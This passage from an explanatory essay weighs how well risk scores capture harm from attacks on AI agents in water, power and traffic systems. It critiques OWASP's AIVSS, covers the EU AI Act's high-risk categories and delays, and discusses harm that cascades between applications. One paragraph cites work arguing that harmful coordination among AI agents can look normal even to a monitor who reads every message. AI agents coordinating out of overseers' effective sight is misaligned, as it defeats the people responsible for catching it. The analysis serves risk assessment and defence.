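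This happens because the formula doesn't count the people who depend on the agent. The water example also records no impact beyond the agent's own system, even though a whole city has lost its supply.

AIVSS also gives limited credit for a good fallback. Strong safeguards would lower the water score to 6.1, and the formula can't reduce a score by more than a third. In Braham, manual control and a full tower prevented nearly all of the harm. AIVSS was designed to help companies decide which weaknesses to fix first. It may do that well for office software, where agents differ more in their tools and permissions than in how many people need them. OWASP is also working on decision trees to turn the scores into decisions that suit each organisation.

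An AIVSS score can't serve as the harm term in the formula for expected harm. OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 is not the same size as the step from 9 to 10, so even an average of scores is meaningless.

The European Union's AI Act takes a simpler approach and sorts AI systems by use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including as safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will have to meet requirements including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties.

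According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, such as those that manage traffic. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, such as a vehicle's safety components. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the rules were delayed because the standards and other support that companies need were not ready.

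The Act takes the application into account, but its single high-risk category could include both a signal at a quiet village junction and one outside a hospital. Tjhay and colleagues also point out that the Act requires robustness without giving a detailed method for measuring it, which their tests were meant to provide. The Act covers only AI systems, so it would probably not apply to ordinary controllers with fixed rules, like those that attackers hit in July 2026.

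### Harm that crosses from one application to another

Sorting attacks by application can miss harm that starts in one and ends in another. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, a stalled driverless taxi held up an ambulance. An assessor who looked only at the power supply would probably not have counted that delay. An attack on a water utility can also leave a fire crew without pressure at the hydrant.

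Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make a more general version of this objection. They argue that nobody can predict cascading failures by studying each agent on its own, and that harmful coordination may look like normal behaviour even to someone who can read every message.

One reply is to still start from the application but follow the consequences to wherever they do harm. Jayaratne and colleagues do this for road traffic. They object that ISO/SAE 21434 stops at the vehicle, so they add a step in which the assessor assumes the attack succeeds, simulates the traffic with and without it, and reports the changes in speed and flow and the severity of any crashes. They leave the standard's feasibility ratings unchanged.

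The result still depends on the area the assessor measures. In the study's third simulation, a hacked roadside transmitter sends false speed limits and a false lane closure to automated cars. When 60% of the cars were automated, average speed fell to 58% of normal on the kilometre that the transmitter covered. Over that kilometre and the two before it, the same attack reduced average speed to 79% of normal, a reduction the study rates as negligible.

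A wider boundary would also include harm in other applications, such as the delayed ambulance, but only where the assessor knows about the connection. This is a serious limit, since CISA warned that even well-run water utilities can miss connections to their own controllers.
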